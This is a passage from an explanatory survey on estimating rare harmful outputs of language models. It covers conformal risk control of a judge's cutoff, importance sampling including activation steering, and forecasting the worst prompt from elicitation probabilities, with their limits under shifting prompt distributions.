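1. The model gives several responses to each of a set of calibration prompts. People rate the harm of every response, and the automated judge scores it.
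2. For each possible cutoff, the algorithm finds the responses that would get through and records the worst human rating among them. If none would get through, the model declines to respond, which counts as zero harm.
3. It computes the CVaR of these worst ratings across prompts and adds a margin for sampling error.
4. It picks the highest cutoff for which this figure, and the figure for every lower cutoff, is within the limit.

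Raising the cutoff can only let more responses through, so the worst rating never falls, and a search over this one number is enough. The method belongs to conformal risk control, a family of techniques that use held-out data to choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee. With enough calibration prompts, the CVaR of human ratings stays within the limit with at least the chosen confidence.

The guarantee holds regardless of the automated judge's quality. But if the judge's scores correlate weakly with human ratings, the cutoff has to be very low, and the model may have to generate many responses before one meets it.

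In the experiments, Llama 2 7B generated 40 responses to each of 10,000 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. The algorithm chose the cutoff on 60% of the prompts and tested it on the rest. The CVaR stayed within the limit in every setting, across tail fractions of 50%, 25% and 10%. Generating extra responses took less compute when the judge agreed more closely with the human ratings.

However, Chen and colleagues simulated the human ratings of these responses with the toxicity classifier Detoxify, and retrained it on a biased sample to serve as the automated judge. The experiment is a reasonable check of the statistics, but it provides no evidence about how consistently people would rate severe harm.

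The tail fractions are also far too large for failures as rare as Model B's. The main version relies on a normal approximation, so it can fail in the same way as the t-test when the calibration data contain no grave outputs. Chen and colleagues tested a more cautious version with a guarantee that holds for any sample size. With 6,000 calibration prompts, its margin is so wide that the bound on CVaR equals the highest possible rating for any tail fraction below about 1.8%. Lowering that 1.8% threshold to 0.001% would take about 18 billion prompts.

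The guarantee also depends on how the developer uses the filter. Chen and colleagues suggest generating responses until one scores below the cutoff. But when no response to a calibration prompt gets through, the calculation counts the model as declining to respond. To keep the guarantee, the deployed model should also decline after a fixed number of attempts, because continued sampling could eventually produce a harmful response that the judge wrongly scores below the cutoff.

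### Making rare outputs common enough to measure

If ordinary sampling almost never produces a failure, a developer can sample from a different distribution in which failures are common and correct for the change. This is called importance sampling. If $p$ is the original distribution and $q$ is the new one, then

$$P_{z \sim p}(\text{failure}) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\left[\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{failure}\}\right].$$

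Suppose a modified version of Model B makes each grave output 10,000 times more probable, so that grave outputs make up 10% of its outputs. About 100 of 1,000 samples from the modified version will be grave. Counting each as one ten-thousandth of a grave output gives the correct estimate for Model B, one in 100,000.

Wu and Hilton (2024) ran an early test of this idea in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used transformers with one, two or four layers and prompts made of randomly chosen tokens, such as strings of hexadecimal characters. A "failure" occurred when the model gave a particular token the highest probability of coming next. They found the true probabilities of failure by running each model on about 4.3 billion prompts, then chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method was limited to 65,536 model runs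 to estimate these probabilities.

Two of the methods used importance sampling, following gradients to find prompts that made the target token more likely. A third, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), recorded the model's internal activations on ordinary prompts and split each into two parts. It then combined every first part with every second part, which turned $n$ samples into $n^2$ artificial ones. QLD didn't need to find prompts that made the target token more likely, but it works only if the two parts are close to independent.

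Both importance sampling methods did better than QLD, which did better than a simple normal approximation. But Wu and Hilton note that importance sampling fails when a triggering prompt is too hard to find, and the estimate may then be zero. Zero estimates were common enough that Wu and Hilton had to adjust the results before scoring them, using a formula fitted to tokens with known probabilities.

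Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that a developer estimating an unknown probability can't make that adjustment. They scored the unadjusted estimates on the same kind of test and added a method that breaks one very rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, a one-in-100,000 event can be the last of five steps, each with a 10% chance once the previous one has happened. The algorithm starts with a population of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, copies and varies them, and repeats. The estimate is the product of the shares kept at each step.

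The importance sampling methods often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD tended to overestimate. The new method had less bias than QLD, but its errors varied more from token to token. When underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well as QLD on the two-layer model. QLD did better when underestimates counted much more heavily, and that weighting is probably closer to what a safety test needs.

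The reference probabilities in these tests were also uncertain. A one-in-a-billion event happens about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so its measured probability has a relative standard error of 48%. Parulekar and Liu describe their method as a way to estimate risk, not as certification. It hasn't been tested beyond single tokens and very small models.

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole harmful responses from larger models. They created the distribution $q$ by activation steering, which shifts a model's internal activations in a direction that makes harmful answers more likely. A stronger shift produces more failures but also moves the steered model further from the original, which makes the estimate noisier. They therefore used a subset of the questions to choose one steered model that balanced these two effects, and used it for all their estimates.

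The estimate can still be far too low if the steered model misses some kinds of failure. Suppose half of Model B's grave outputs are instructions for chemical weapons and half are for cyberattacks, and steering makes only the chemical ones more common. A sample of 1,000 may then contain plenty of chemical weapons instructions and none for cyberattacks, and the estimate will be about half the true rate. If instructions for a cyberattack appear and steering has made that output 50 times less probable, it counts as 50 failures. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage, and aims for a $q$ that makes all kinds of failure more common by similar factors. This is hard to check for kinds of failure that nobody has thought of.

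### Forecasting from near misses

To work around the lack of failures, Jones and colleagues measure each test prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the prompt produces the harmful behaviour. For a specific harmful text, a developer can calculate this from the model's token probabilities without sampling the text. A prompt that the model has always refused can therefore still have an elicitation probability of, say, one in 3,000.

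The forecast works as follows:

1. The developer calculates the elicitation probability $p$ of each test prompt and converts it to a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$.
2. For the ten highest scores, the method fits a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
3. It extends the line to a share of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of prompts in the deployment. This gives a forecast for the worst prompt among them.

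A straight line means that $-\ln p$ for the worst prompt shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In this invented example, it halves:

| Prompts | $-\ln p$ for the worst prompt | Chance of a harmful response to it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4 | 1 in 55 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2 | 1 in 7 |

A test with 1,000 prompts would probably produce no harmful response, but the forecast shows that a larger deployment is likely to include a prompt that often produces one.

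Jones and colleagues tried this on prompts asking for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If the 1.7 average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

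The method underestimated the risk in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for the bell curve. In a more realistic test, responses sampled from Claude 3.5 Haiku were checked for a keyword that suggested useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts. These results are useful for a test that may contain no failures, but the errors are too large to verify a strict limit. The deployments were also at most a thousand times larger than the tests, and real deployments can be far larger.

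The forecast depends on the line staying straight beyond the test data. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) lists several common distributions for which it doesn't, including the normal distribution. The test prompts also have to include the kinds of prompt that cause the highest risk in deployment. If Model B's failures all come from one prompt in 100,000, a test with 1,000 prompts will usually miss it. The line then describes only the other prompts, and the forecast can be much too low.

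### When deployment prompts differ from test prompts

All of these methods can fail if users send different prompts from those in the test. If some prompts may become up to ten times more common than in the test, 300,000 clean samples rule out only rates above one in 10,000, instead of one in 100,000. The samples also provide no evidence about new jailbreaks that could not have appeared in the test.

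A certified mean can be even more fragile because cost scores can be negative. In the HC-RLHF example, half the responses have a cost score of 5 and half have a score of −6. If the responses scoring 5 all come from one type of prompt, and that type's share of prompts grows from 50% to 60%, the mean rises from −0.5 to 0.6 and the model no longer meets the limit. The guarantee assumes the same mix of prompts in training and deployment, a limitation stated in the paper.

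The cutoff in Chen and colleagues' filter stays the same when the prompts change. A new kind of prompt may draw harmful responses that the automated judge scores as safe, and the filter will let these through. Chen and colleagues suggest giving more weight to calibration prompts of the kinds that have become more common, which requires knowing how the mix of prompts has changed.

Importance sampling estimates the failure rate over a distribution of prompts that the developer specifies. Wu and Hilton suggest making this distribution broad enough to give every possible deployment prompt at least a small probability. If a particular jailbreak has a probability of one in a trillion under that distribution, the method has to detect failure rates that small, which is a thousand times lower than the lowest rate in their experiments. The definition of failure also has to be strict enough that random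 prompts don't trigger it by accident.

Jones and colleagues didn't test their forecasts on a changed mix of prompts. They suggest drawing test prompts from past usage or a small beta test, and continuing to measure the highest elicitation probability among real prompts after release. Continued measurement would help the developer notice gradual changes in what users ask for, but it would help less against an attacker who adapts to the model, because the attacker's new prompt may succeed before the developer has measured it.
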